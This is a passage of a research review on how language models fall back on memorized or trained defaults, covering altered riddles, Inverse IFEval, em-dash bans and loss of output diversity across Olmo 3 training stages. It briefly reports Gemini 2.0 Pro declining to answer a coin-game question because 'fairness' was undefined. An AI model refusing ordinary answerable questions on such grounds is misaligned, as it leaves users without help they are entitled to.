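Looking for a trick is sometimes reasonable. Someone who describes four people with four fish and asks "How can this be possible?" implies that something needs explaining. Fascendini and colleagues partly allowed for this by accepting inventive answers that were logically valid. They also concede that expecting a trick may be sound statistical inference, since most riddles online have one. But they reply that the models still failed to check whether the question needed one. Most people given the same wording took it literally, which supports their reply.

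### What warnings, examples and longer reasoning change

A model might treat "drifting" as a mistake and answer the question it infers the user meant. Yan and colleagues tested this by adding a notice that the problem contained no mistakes and should be taken literally. The notice raised scores on the altered text problems by about 5 points on average, and by more for some models, such as o1, which rose from 30 to 41 per cent.

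The notice also lowered scores on the original problems by about 3 points on average, and Gemini 2.0 Pro's score fell from 82 to 44. Some answers became pedantic. For a problem about whether a coin game was fair, Gemini's response was that it could not answer because the problem had not defined fairness.

Examples helped too. Yan and colleagues published detailed results for nine of the leading models, and their scores on the altered text problems average as follows:

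| Added to the prompt | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 |
| One other altered problem with its solution | 28 |
| The original problem with its solution | 29 |
| The notice | 32 |
| Five other altered problems with their solutions | 34 |
| The original problem with its solution, and the notice | 37 |

The same nine models averaged 79 per cent on the unaltered problems, so even the best combination recovered less than a quarter of the loss. The original problem helped even though its solution is the one the model has to avoid, perhaps because seeing the two versions together made the difference easier to notice.

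Models did even worse on the 32 text problems in RoR-Bench that have no solution, and none handled more than 15 per cent of them correctly without help. When the prompt included both the notice and an example of another unsolvable problem, GPT-4.5's score rose from 13 to 58 per cent, but DeepSeek-R1's rose only from 3 to 11.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tried prohibitions, such as telling the model not to make assumptions about missing information. Accuracy on the variants rose by 4.7 to 10.1 points in all five open models. They also rewrote 43 open-ended variants as closed questions. In one, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without using the bridge or wetting its fur. The new version asks whether it is more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald, rather than how the dog crossed. They refined the new wording by checking how the target models responded to it, so higher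 scores on these questions would partly reflect that tuning.

The riddle experiment provides no evidence about these remedies, because Fascendini and colleagues used one neutral prompt throughout and report that no model answered in a thinking mode.

Evidence on longer reasoning is mixed. The cleanest comparisons switch extended thinking on and off in the same model. In RoR-Bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 26.8 per cent on the altered problems without thinking and 25.1 per cent with it, while Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 21.4 to 23.8 per cent. On the original problems, thinking raised Claude's score by about 3 points and Gemini's by about 8. Thinking therefore helped the models carry out familiar methods but did little to stop them from choosing the wrong method. The published summary of o1's reasoning about the drifting boat illustrates this problem, going straight to calculating the distance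 in the usual way.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report a much bigger benefit from thinking. ChatGPT solved 59.7 per cent of their variants with thinking and 29.5 per cent without. It solved 48 variants only with thinking and 3 only without. But these percentages are identical to the ones they give for o3 and GPT-4o, so the comparison appears to involve two different models, whose training may differ in many other ways. Reasoning models do better on some of these tests, but there is little evidence that the reasoning itself makes the difference.

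### The Stroop test in text

The text version of the Stroop task in *CogBattery* does not depend on memorized text. Each item contains a colour word and a label that stands in for the ink colour, and the model has to report the label. On average, 54 open-weight models were 92.6 per cent accurate when the word and label matched and 55.5 per cent accurate when they conflicted. People's accuracy on the original task fell only from 97.6 to 92.5 per cent. On the conflicting items, models answered with the distracting word 38 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for people.

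Conflict reduced accuracy in the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters by 4 points more than in people (95 per cent interval −3 to 14), so these models may be no more distractible than people. However, nine models is a small sample, and the relationship between size and interference across all the models was not statistically reliable.

If the improvement with size is real, it is the opposite of the trend in Memo Trap, possibly because larger models have memorized more proverbs, whereas a Stroop item has no memorized continuation to strengthen. The text version also lacks the contrast between reading and colour naming that makes the task hard for people, because a model receives both the word and the label as text. Some wrong answers may come from confusion about which one to report. The *CogBattery* results are better evidence of difficulty in ignoring a distractor than of a strong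 memory.

### Which stage of training is responsible

Memo Trap offers the best evidence that pretraining produces these errors. Most of the models that McKenzie and colleagues tested had no post-training, and accuracy fell as models got larger in series from several developers. A model can therefore give a memorized ending instead of following the instruction, even without any habit from post-training. But these results don't show how strong this tendency remains in a finished assistant, because base models have had no special training in following instructions.

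The case for pretraining as the cause is weaker in *Embers of Autoregression*. McCoy and colleagues attribute their results to next-word prediction and leave instruction tuning out of the analysis because pretraining takes much longer. But a short stage of training can still have a large effect. If raters prefer typical text, preference training also favours likely text and could have widened the accuracy gap between likely and unlikely answers. Comparing GPT-4 with a finished reasoning model such as o1 cannot separate the effects of pretraining from those of preference training.

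Fascendini and colleagues tested directly for memorization by giving each model the first 40 per cent of a genuine riddle and asking it to continue word for word. For each standard deviation increase in recall of a riddle, the odds of a correct answer were 43 per cent higher on that riddle and 24 per cent lower on its look-alike. One would expect this if the model retrieves the stock answer, although the test can't show whether the model learned the riddle in pretraining or from fine-tuning examples.

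However, something besides memory determines whether a model uses the answer it has memorized. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43 per cent of the riddles almost word for word, but Claude scored 35 per cent on the look-alikes and Gemini scored 86 per cent. Post-training is an obvious possible cause, but the two models come from different companies and also differ in pretraining.

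A habit of correcting supposed errors could also explain some failures on altered puzzles. Developers want assistants to understand badly worded requests, so post-training may reward a model for answering the question the user probably meant. The modest benefit of the notice in RoR-Bench is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, since a strong enough habit could persist despite the notice. When Yan and colleagues used GPT-4o to mark the answers, it disputed the answer key unless they firmly told it not to in the prompt. They took this as another sign of recitation, but a trained habit of correction would produce the same behavior.

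The copying test from the Inverse Scaling Prize suggests that pretraining and post-training both contribute to prepotent responses. Models with only pretraining already corrected the typing errors they were asked to copy, and models with assistant training showed the stronger trend. Both stages may also teach a model to assume that every problem has a solution, since puzzles on the web usually come with answers and reinforcement learning on checkable answers requires problems that have them.

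A more direct test would give the same altered puzzles to the base and post-trained versions of one model, with enough examples for the base model to follow the format. Another would remove the memorized text by editing the weights, then check whether the errors disappear. Researchers can also test post-training habits by writing instructions that contradict conventions taught in post-training, as in the benchmark Inverse IFEval.

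## Tests that set an instruction against conventions taught in post-training

People who write example answers for fine-tuning usually make them correct and well organized. They seldom misspell a word on purpose or squeeze ten pieces of advice into one paragraph. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei, Miao et al., 2025) tested whether models trained on such answers will drop these conventions when a user tells them to. The researchers had helped prepare fine-tuning data and suspected that its conventions become hard to override.

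### How Inverse IFEval works

The team listed the conventions in widely used fine-tuning datasets and reversed them to produce eight types of instruction. Experts wrote sample questions for each type and kept only those that every reviewer approved. Language models then generated many more questions following the same pattern, and experts reviewed the ones that passed an automatic filter. The benchmark has 1,012 questions on 23 subjects, half in English and half in Chinese.

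The table gives an example of each type. The averages come from the published English scores of all 22 models.

| Type | Example | Average English score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Code without comments | Write a database command with no comments in the code | 78 |
| Counterfactual answering | Say who wrote *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, using only a passage that credits H. G. Wells | 70 |
| Mid-turn instruction modification | Say how many sides a triangle has, after several questions about gemstones that the user withdraws | 63 |
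| Intentional textual flaws | Write three sentences with one, two and three typing errors | 60 |
| Deliberately incorrect answers | Answer ten easy questions, but get only five right | 59 |
| Instructional induction | Say how far two people run on a 400-metre path, given their speeds | 54 |
| Counter-conventional formatting | Give ten pieces of fitness advice without a list or separate paragraphs | 45 |
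| Question correction | Answer a multiple-choice sum that has no correct option | 35 |

Some of these requests are odd, and the team does not claim that they are useful in themselves. It compares them to IQ test questions, which people rarely meet in daily life. Other requests are ordinary. Programmers ask for code without comments, and many users ask for answers without bullet points.

English scores on *Inverse IFEval* ranged from 75.66 per cent for o3-high, OpenAI's o3 at its high reasoning setting, to 30.43 per cent for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. All the models date from 2025, with GPT-5 among the newest. A model that follows conventional instructions well may still do badly on reversed ones. The larger Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct ranked fifth on IFEval, an older test that uses conventional instructions, but 15th on *Inverse IFEval*.

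On most of the questions they failed, the models could produce an answer that followed the instruction, but they often gave it too little probability for it to appear on the first attempt. When the team sampled 32 answers to each question and counted only the best, four of the five models tested scored close to 90 per cent or higher. A few of these successes may be luck, since a model that makes random mistakes will sometimes get exactly five answers out of ten wrong.

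### When thinking helps

Models that reason at length before answering generally did better. In English, the Thinking version of Qwen3-235B scored 54.22 per cent and the Instruct version 40.28. For the smaller Qwen3-30B, the scores were 49.21 and 30.43. The gaps were wider in Chinese, at 27 and 30 points. The team argues that thinking helps because it lets a model reflect on what it learned in fine-tuning before it answers.

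The Qwen comparison can't isolate the effect of thinking, because Alibaba released the two versions as separate models with different post-training. Doubao-Seed-1.6 allows a better test, since the same model can run with thinking on, off or set automatically by the model. It did best with thinking on. On the Chinese questions, it did worse with the automatic setting than with thinking off.

Thinking did not help with every convention. On questions with no correct option, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 6 per cent in English, while the Instruct version scored 35. The smaller pair showed the same pattern, with 11 per cent for the thinking model and 27 for the Instruct model, and so did both pairs in Chinese. In one example of how a thinking model can fail on these questions, Claude Opus 4 correctly worked out that an empty cup weighed 75 grams and noticed that this was not among the options, but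 then chose 45 grams as a reasonable middle value.

In that example, the model reached the right answer in its reasoning but still followed its habit of choosing an option. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers may strengthen this habit, but not inevitably, since OpenAI's reasoning models scored between 54 and 66 per cent on the same type of task.

### Learned facts and trained formats

Two of the eight types seem to allow a direct comparison of the sources of prepotent responses. Counterfactual answering sets the instruction against a fact the model has learned, such as who wrote a famous novel, and counter-conventional formatting sets it against a trained style. Claude Opus 4 scored 85.19 per cent on the first in English and 47.47 on the second, and GPT-5-high scored 76.54 and 72.73. All 22 models did better on counterfactual answering, which at face value suggests that trained formats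 are harder to override than learned facts.

The result is less consistent in Chinese. The average gap shrinks from 25 points in English to 14, and three models score in the reverse order. One of them, GPT-5-high, scores 64.81 per cent on counterfactual answering and 80.47 on formatting, though its gap was already small in English. Each language has only 41 formatting questions, so a difference of four points is fewer than two questions.

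The two types also differ in difficulty. To answer the question about *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, a model only has to copy a name from the passage. Many formatting questions forbid both lists and paragraph breaks, and the model must obey both bans throughout a long answer. When Claude Opus 4 had to describe planning a week's trip without a list or "segmented form", it avoided lists but divided its prose into paragraphs, so the answer failed.

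Other language models mark the answers, and the team chose the judge model and its prompt separately for each type. The judges' overall accuracy against scores checked by human experts rose from 88 to 98 per cent as the team refined them, but an overall figure does not show that marking was equally strict across types. One formatting question asked for 23 high-protein foods and prohibited "bullet point format". OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used a numbered list, which counted as a failure, although some users would accept it.

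The categories are loose. One question classed as counterfactual answering required adding the letter "b" to the end of every word, which contradicts no fact. Code without comments, like formatting, opposes a trained style, because fine-tuning data for programming favours thorough comments. Yet models left out comments more reliably than they followed any other type of instruction in the benchmark. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 85 per cent on code without comments and 22 per cent on formatting. If the comparison had used code to represent trained style, trained style would have looked easier to override than learned facts.

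It is also uncertain which training stage produced each default. The team attributes all eight to fine-tuning data, based on its experience with annotation. For counterfactual answering, it argues that the reference texts in this data are nearly always accurate, so the text and the truth rarely conflict during fine-tuning. But a model most likely learned who wrote *The Hound of the Baskervilles* in pretraining. The habit of writing in lists and paragraphs could also come from pretraining, since both were common on the web. The questions about runners and farm animals resemble the altered puzzles whose stock solutions may come from either stage.

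*Inverse IFEval* cites the poor scores of Qwen's Instruct models as a sign that the benchmark detects the effects of fine-tuning. However, the Thinking models that outscored them had also been post-trained, and the team tested no base models, so the comparison between Instruct and Thinking models is suggestive at best.

### Banning markdown, then banning the dash

Many readers treat the em dash, the long dash that sets off part of a sentence, as a sign that a chatbot wrote the text. It is also easier to count than a style of formatting. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) measured how often twelve assistant models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek used em dashes, and whether they stopped when told to.

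Each model wrote 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics, except Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote on only three because of usage limits. The models wrote first without restrictions and then with an instruction to write flowing prose without markdown, the notation chatbots use to format headings, lists and bold type. Freeburg counted the dashes and markdown features in about 240,000 words of output.

The models almost always obeyed the ban on markdown. Eleven produced no headings, lists or bold type, and Claude Haiku 3.5 produced about one such feature per 1,000 words. Formatting scores were low in *Inverse IFEval*, where GPT-4.1 achieved only 45 per cent in English, but the tasks differed. An essay is normally prose, and Freeburg's instruction allowed paragraphs, whereas a request for 23 foods or ten tips invites a list. The same habit can be easy to override in one task and difficult in another,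 so a formatting score is hard to interpret without knowing the task.

Em dashes disappeared less uniformly. GPT-4.1's rate fell only from 10.62 to 9.10 per 1,000 words, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 9.09 to 0.19 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.53 to zero. Meta's two Llama models used no em dashes under either condition. For comparison, eight published essays by human writers averaged 3.23 and ranged from 0.33 to 17.12.

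Continuing to use dashes under a ban on markdown is not disobedience, since the instruction does not mention them. Freeburg therefore ran a second experiment with four of the models, adding a condition that also said not to use em dashes. It gives the following rates per 1,000 words:

| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
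| Markdown banned | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Markdown and em dashes banned | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The last row shows the most direct test of a prepotent response, an explicit instruction to use no dashes. GPT-4.1 cut its dashes by two thirds but still used about four per 1,000 words, more than the human average. DeepSeek V3 also broke the rule, though less often.

A model that follows a convention strongly by default may still drop it when instructed. DeepSeek V3 and Claude Opus 4.6 used dashes at nearly the same rate when free to do so, but only Claude eliminated them on request. Preference training can mathematically produce either result, depending on whether the reward for dashes takes the user's instruction into account. Freeburg's data can't show which kind of reward either company used.

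The problem was worse in longer texts. When Freeburg requested 5,000-word essays on three topics, GPT-4.1 used 14.03 dashes per 1,000 words without restrictions and 6.97 under the explicit ban. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 12.91 and dropped to zero under either ban. Freeburg attributes the increase to the greater number of transitions in a longer essay, but that would explain a higher rate only if longer essays also had more transitions per 1,000 words. Alternatively, the instruction may lose influence as the text grows, but three topics are too few to settle the matter.

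### A base model with almost no dashes

Freeburg proposes that em dashes are a remnant of markdown. Pretraining data includes much markdown from sites such as GitHub, where hyphens introduce list items and rows of hyphens divide sections. A model may therefore learn to associate all kinds of dashes with boundaries between ideas. The em dash is not part of markdown, but it is the only one of these dashes that is also normal punctuation in prose, so a model told to avoid markdown may still use it. Post-training then strengthens or weakens the tendency.

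Freeburg compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on ten essay topics to separate the effects of pretraining and post-training. The base model used 0.49 dashes per 1,000 words, and the tuned model used none. Markdown features fell from 28 to 5. In this model family, post-training appears to have suppressed both habits.

The base model's rate comes from four dashes in 8,186 words, and all four could have come from one or two essays. The tuned model's zero is more reliable, because the two Llama models in the main experiment also produced none in about 40,000 words. Even if the base model's rate is accurate, it is well below the average for the human essays. Pretraining seems to have made this model able to use em dashes but not strongly inclined to.

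The comparison also can't show that post-training amplified the habit in GPT-4.1 or Claude, because their base models might already have used many dashes. Freeburg acknowledges this gap and says it exists because OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek have not released base weights. But DeepSeek published the base version of V3. Running it on the same topics would show whether post-training raised the rate in a model that uses many dashes and does not fully obey a ban.

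The evidence for the markdown explanation is weaker still. Freeburg did not measure how often dashes mark boundaries in any training corpus, and models that use more markdown do not consistently use more dashes. Per 1,000 words, Claude Opus 4.6 used about one markdown feature and nine dashes, while GPT-4o Mini used six markdown features and four dashes. Freeburg concedes that the explanation is also hard to refute, because it attributes many dashes to amplification in post-training and few dashes to suppression.

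One independent researcher ran the study, using a single kind of writing and one essay per topic in each condition. Rates for the same model shifted between experiments, with GPT-5.4, for example, using 1.43 dashes per 1,000 words in one unrestricted test and 0.75 in the other. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the gap between GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 under the bans is too large to dismiss for that reason.

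### Older books, or people who liked dashes

The main rival explanation also begins with pretraining, but with books instead of markdown. Goedecke notes in *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?* that GPT-3.5, released in late 2022, did not overuse the dash, but that less than two years later GPT-4o used about ten times as many. In between, AI companies sought more high-quality text. Court filings show that Anthropic began scanning printed books in February 2024, and Goedecke assumes that OpenAI did something similar. If these books were older than the pirated ones already in the training data, they would have contained more dashes, because dash use in English peaked around 1860.

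The size of that peak is a problem for the theory. A historical study that Goedecke cites puts dashes at about 3.5 per 1,000 words in 1860, compared with roughly 2.5 to 2.75 in recent decades. In Freeburg's essays, GPT-4.1 used dashes at three times the 1860 rate. Some novels come close to that. *Jane Eyre* has about 11 per 1,000 words, according to *The Em Dash*, an episode of the podcast 99% Invisible. But a model would have to reproduce the punctuation of such novels rather than that of most other text it was trained on, without adopting the rest of their style. Goedecke raises a similar doubt, asking why chatbots don't write more like *Moby-Dick*, and describes the theory as largely speculation.

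Others think models use em dashes because they save tokens. StatsChat (2025) summarizes an analysis by Maria Sukhareva that attributes the habit to both token savings and the influence of older books. Goedecke accepts the explanation about books but not the one about tokens, since a comma would often be just as short. Neither Sukhareva's account nor Goedecke's explains why Llama's tuned models use no em dashes, unless their training data was very different.

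Raters may have liked the dash. One version of this idea is that OpenAI's raters in countries such as Kenya and Nigeria preferred the features of their own English, an explanation people also give for overused words such as "delve". Goedecke checked a collection of Nigerian English and found that dashes made up 0.022 per cent of the words, less than a tenth of the general rate. That counts against a dialect effect, but raters from anywhere could still have found dashes conversational or elegant.

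The most direct testimony comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. When the podcaster Theo Von asked him about the model's em dashes, he replied that "a lot of users like em dashes, so we added more em dashes", and that there were now too many. 99% Invisible, which includes the exchange, doubts that this is the full explanation. Altman did not say how OpenAI added them, but he was describing the work of a team that decides how the model should behave, which suggests post-training. If his account is right, OpenAI deliberately trained the model to use more em dashes, even if the base model already tended to use them.

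Both accounts can be true. Models could have learned the dash from books or markdown, and approval could then have made them use it often. Freeburg also takes this view. The sharp drop from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4 suggests that a developer can reduce the habit, though OpenAI has not published what changed between the two models.

### OpenAI's announcement

Users had complained for some time that ChatGPT kept using em dashes after they told it to stop. OpenAI addressed the complaint in November 2025, when it released GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) promises better adherence to custom instructions, a setting in which users state preferences for all their conversations. In *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, OpenAI's Fidji Simo conceded that such instructions had not always worked, gave the em dash as an example, and promised that they would now hold over many turns of a conversation.

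Two days after the release, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would finally leave out em dashes if users asked for this in their custom instructions. According to heise online's *Sam Altman*, OpenAI was slightly more cautious, describing ChatGPT as "better" at avoiding them when explicitly instructed, and the default did not change. Digital Trends warned that a request made in the conversation might still fail.

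The release page illustrates the change with another instruction, to always answer in six words. When asked where to travel in the summer, GPT-5 suggests Japan in a six-word sentence, then adds a paragraph of alternatives and offers more help. GPT-5.1 Instant lists destinations in six words and stops. The example is promotional, but it shows GPT-5 returning to a default after acknowledging the rule.

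OpenAI published no failure rates for em dashes and did not explain how it had fixed the problem. Freeburg's results for GPT-5.4, a later model, provide a limited independent check. GPT-5.4 used no em dashes in ten essays when told not to, even though the instruction was in an ordinary prompt and not in the custom settings. But it used only about one per 1,000 words without the instruction, so it had a much weaker habit to override than GPT-4.1 did. Its compliance could come from better instruction following, a weaker default or both.

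## Output diversity before and after post-training

A ban on em dashes tests whether a model can suppress a default. Researchers can also measure how dominant a default is when no instruction opposes it, by making the same request many times and comparing the answers. This works even with a base model, which follows instructions poorly, so comparing checkpoints can show at which stage of training the default became dominant. Low variety doesn't show that the model would fail if the user asked for something different.

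### From one model to a general claim

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a Conjecture post by the pseudonymous researcher Janus, is an early account of mode collapse in language models. It described how the output of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was much more confident and less varied than that of the base model davinci. The original title ended with "due to RLHF", but Janus then learned from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model. Janus changed the title and asked readers to substitute "mystery method" wherever the post mentioned RLHF. A separate correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, explains that OpenAI had used a "similar but slightly different" method with the same human feedback data.

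The method was FeedME, so the best-known example of collapse "due to RLHF" had learned by imitating highly rated samples.

A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, measured collapse as a fall in entropy, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on a few options. In its early experiments, text-davinci-002 had collapsed more than models trained with RLHF, and some RLHF models had higher entropy than base models. A commenter on the post had the opposite impression from working with samples, ranking davinci as the most varied, followed by text-davinci-002 and then text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with RLHF, unlike text-davinci-002.

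Many people still blame RLHF. *Generative AI mode collapse* describes a severe loss of diversity as a side effect of "preference-learning approaches like RLHF", though it also mentions instruction tuning. One of its examples, models refusing to write unrhymed poetry, is a prepotent response in the full sense.

There is better evidence that RLHF reduces output diversity. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, found that models' outputs varied less after RLHF than after SFT. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the loss affected both repeated answers to one prompt and answers to different prompts. But this comparison doesn't measure how much variety SFT had already removed.

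West and Potts (2025) found that base models beat aligned models, meaning those that have been through post-training, at randomness and creativity. This comparison measures the total effect of post-training, but researchers need the checkpoints in between to divide that effect among the stages. Earlier attempts to do so reached different conclusions. Karouzos and colleagues cite work that attributed the loss of diversity in storytelling to DPO, in creative tasks to the reward step, and in reasoning to SFT.

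### How to measure variety

One way to measure variety is to count distinct n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. The simple share of n-grams that are distinct is biased against long answers, because any text repeats itself more as it grows. Karouzos and colleagues correct for this by dividing the number of distinct n-grams, U, by the number expected from T random draws out of a vocabulary of size V, where T is the total number of n-grams in the answers:

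U / (V · [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T])

They average this score over n-grams of one to five tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and 1,000 n-grams, the expected number of distinct n-grams is about 995, so answers with 500 distinct n-grams score about 0.5. The score measures only variety in wording, so sixteen versions of one joke can score well if each uses different words.

Embedding distance measures how much answers differ in meaning. An embedding model converts each answer into a vector (a list of numbers), and answers with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The diversity score is 1 minus the average cosine over all pairs of answers (120 pairs for sixteen answers).

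The Vendi Score uses the same cosines to estimate the effective number of distinct answers. It is computed from a K × K table of the cosines between all K answers, with every entry divided by K. The score is exp(−Σ λ log λ), where the λs are the table's eigenvalues, which describe how the answers are spread over independent directions. It equals 1 if all the answers are identical and K if they are all unrelated.

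Suppose a model gives 16 answers that fall into two groups, where answers in the same group are identical and answers in different groups are unrelated. If each group has eight answers, the embedding distance is 0.53 and the effective number is 2. If one group has 15 answers and the other has one, the distance is 0.125 and the effective number is about 1.26, so a rare alternative raises both scores only slightly. Both scores come from the same embeddings, so they are not independent evidence, and neither measures the quality of the answers.

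### Thirteen checkpoints of one model family

Karouzos and colleagues applied these measures to 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, all with 7 billion parameters. The developers of Olmo 3 trained three lines of models from one base model and released the intermediate checkpoints.

The Think models reason at length before answering. Their SFT stage uses about 2.3 million examples of reasoning by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. They then go through DPO on about 200,000 pairs of answers, followed by reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The Instruct models answer directly. They go through the same three stages with different data, and their SFT examples leave out the reasoning and come from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. The RL-Zero line skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning to the base model. It has six checkpoints, which differ in the kind of task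 rewarded and the length of training.

The 15 tasks include summarizing news articles, programming, math, writing stories and answering questions about contested values. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt, removed any reasoning, and measured the diversity of the final answers. The table gives the average change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

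| Stage | Think (%) | Instruct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Diversity kept at the end | 38 | 34 |

The RL-Zero models kept 93 per cent of the base model's output diversity on average. Embedding distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the final Think model and 0.11 in the final Instruct model. The effective number of distinct answers fell from about 3.4 to 1.8.

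After post-training, the answers often became more varied in wording but less varied in meaning. On story prompts, the Think line's n-gram score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone using only the n-gram score would conclude that post-training made the stories more diverse. The base model's n-gram score may be low partly because base models often repeat themselves within a story.

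The averages combine tasks with very different results, particularly in the Instruct line. On a test of predicting a program's output, SFT removed 9 per cent of the base model's diversity and DPO removed 63 per cent. On general requests from real users, SFT removed 61 per cent and DPO only 2 per cent. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, DPO raised diversity by 21 points and reinforcement learning then lowered it by 37. SFT caused a larger loss than DPO on nine of the 15 tasks. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that broader training data shifts the sharpest drop to DPO, but that holds for only the other six tasks, and the average loss was larger at SFT in both lines.

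### What remains of the case against RLHF

Preference training can't be the only cause of collapse, because the Olmo 3 Think line lost 62 per cent of its diversity before any preference training began. But preference training can still reduce diversity substantially. In the Instruct line, 62 per cent of the base model's diversity remained after SFT, and DPO removed more than a third of that. This agrees with Kirk and colleagues' finding that diversity falls between SFT and RLHF. Their finding is also compatible with the Think result, because more than one stage can reduce diversity.

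Olmo 3 is also not a direct test of RLHF, since its developers used DPO. The two methods share an objective, but a language model judged some of the preference pairs for the Instruct line, so the results provide little evidence of how much human raters' typicality bias contributes.

SFT trains a model to imitate examples, so a narrow set of examples can make its outputs less diverse. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the Think line lost so much diversity because only two teacher models wrote its examples. That is plausible, but the teachers had also been through post-training. If reinforcement learning or preference optimization had narrowed their answers, Olmo 3 would have learned that narrower range through SFT. The checkpoint comparison shows when Olmo 3 lost diversity, but not necessarily which kind of training first caused the loss.

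The 93 per cent figure also does not show that reinforcement learning is harmless to diversity. The RL-Zero models had changed less than the others, and a model that behaves much like the base model should have similar diversity. They answered between 50 and 61 per cent of GSM8K problems correctly on a single attempt, compared with 56 per cent for the base model and 93 per cent for the final Think model. The clearest exception is a code-trained variant with a longer training run, which solved about two thirds of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test on which the base model solved fewer than a fifth. Its answers were as varied as the base model's overall, but its correct programs were less varied, with an embedding distance of 0.07, compared with 0.12 for the base model.

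Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found a clearer loss of diversity from reinforcement learning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base on math problems, rewarding correct final answers. They counted the different answers the model gave to each problem during training and compared this with the number from sampling the starting model equally often. The starting model produced more distinct answers and eventually solved more of the problems.

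The loss of diversity also appeared on problems that the model had never solved. Every attempt at such a problem earns zero reward, so the reward does not favour one wrong answer over another. Song and colleagues conclude that the narrowing spread from problems the model had solved, a likely side effect of shared weights.

The two studies can both be right. Song and colleagues counted final answers, whereas embedding distance compares whole solutions, and solutions with quite different text can end in the same number. The models and their training also differed. Song and colleagues included a KL penalty, and the Olmo 3 developers did not.

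### Confounds in the Olmo 3 comparison

The Think and Instruct lines are less separate than they appear in the table, because the Instruct line's SFT stage started from the Think model after its own SFT, not from the base model. The 38 per cent loss in the table is therefore the net result of two rounds of SFT. The first reduced diversity to 38 per cent of the base level, and the second raised it to 62 per cent.

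The second round is the best evidence in the study that SFT can increase variety as well as reduce it. It is weaker evidence that using more sources caused the increase. Instruct SFT also removed the reasoning from the examples and added new kinds of tasks, and retraining a collapsed model may make its answers more varied whatever data is used. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that this retraining partly explains the recovery. Diversity still fell in the second round on general user requests and on IFEval, the test of conventional instructions.

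The DPO stages also differ. The Instruct line's DPO used about 260,000 pairs, including multi-turn conversations, so its larger effect may come from its data as well as from the greater diversity of the model it started from. Karouzos and colleagues favour the diversity explanation. They argue that when a model has already collapsed, the preferred and rejected answers are both close to its usual answer, which leaves DPO little diversity to remove.

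No one has yet isolated these factors in Olmo 3, for example by training the same base model on the same prompts with two teachers and then with ten. Karouzos and colleagues mostly write, accurately, that the loss "co-varies" with data composition, but in their abstract they make the stronger claim that data composition determines it. All 13 checkpoints also come from one model family at one size. Other developers use different data, and larger models may respond differently.

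Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, so different sampling settings don't explain the loss of diversity. The recommended temperature for the base model is 1.0, and lowering it to 0.6 reduced that model's embedding distance by 11 per cent, so the comparison slightly understates the loss. Removing the reasoning before a Think model's final answer did not restore the lost diversity.

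### Wrong answers and narrower right answers

Some of the diversity lost in post-training has no value to users. A base model makes many mistakes, and mistakes can vary in more ways than correct answers can. If post-training eliminates these mistakes, diversity falls even when the correct answers remain as varied as before.

Karouzos and colleagues estimated the size of this effect on six tasks with checkable answers by measuring embedding distance again among correct answers only. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the distance among all answers fell by 0.202, from 0.291 in the base model to 0.089 in the final Think model. Among correct answers it fell by 0.132, from 0.196 to 0.064, so about 65 per cent of the loss remains after excluding wrong answers. The corresponding figure for the Instruct model is 62 per cent.

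Karouzos and colleagues report that narrowing among correct answers accounts for 83 per cent of the loss of diversity on IFEval, 57 to 64 per cent on the math tasks and less than 10 per cent on HumanEval. For MBPP, their discussion gives 38 per cent, but their averages imply 62 per cent. The 38 per cent may be the share of the loss that comes from removing wrong answers, since the two figures add up to 100.

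Another reason these shares are approximate is that the comparison uses different sets of problems before and after training. Calculating a distance among correct answers requires at least two correct answers to the same prompt, and the base model produced them on fewer prompts than the trained models did. Those prompts were probably easier, which could make the narrowing look larger or smaller than it is.

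The narrowing among correct answers makes it less useful to sample many answers and choose the most common, which is one way to improve accuracy. With 16 samples, this method raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56 to 80 per cent. It raised the final Think model's accuracy, already about 93 per cent, by only 0.4 percentage points, partly because the model had little room to improve and partly because its 16 answers were nearly the same.

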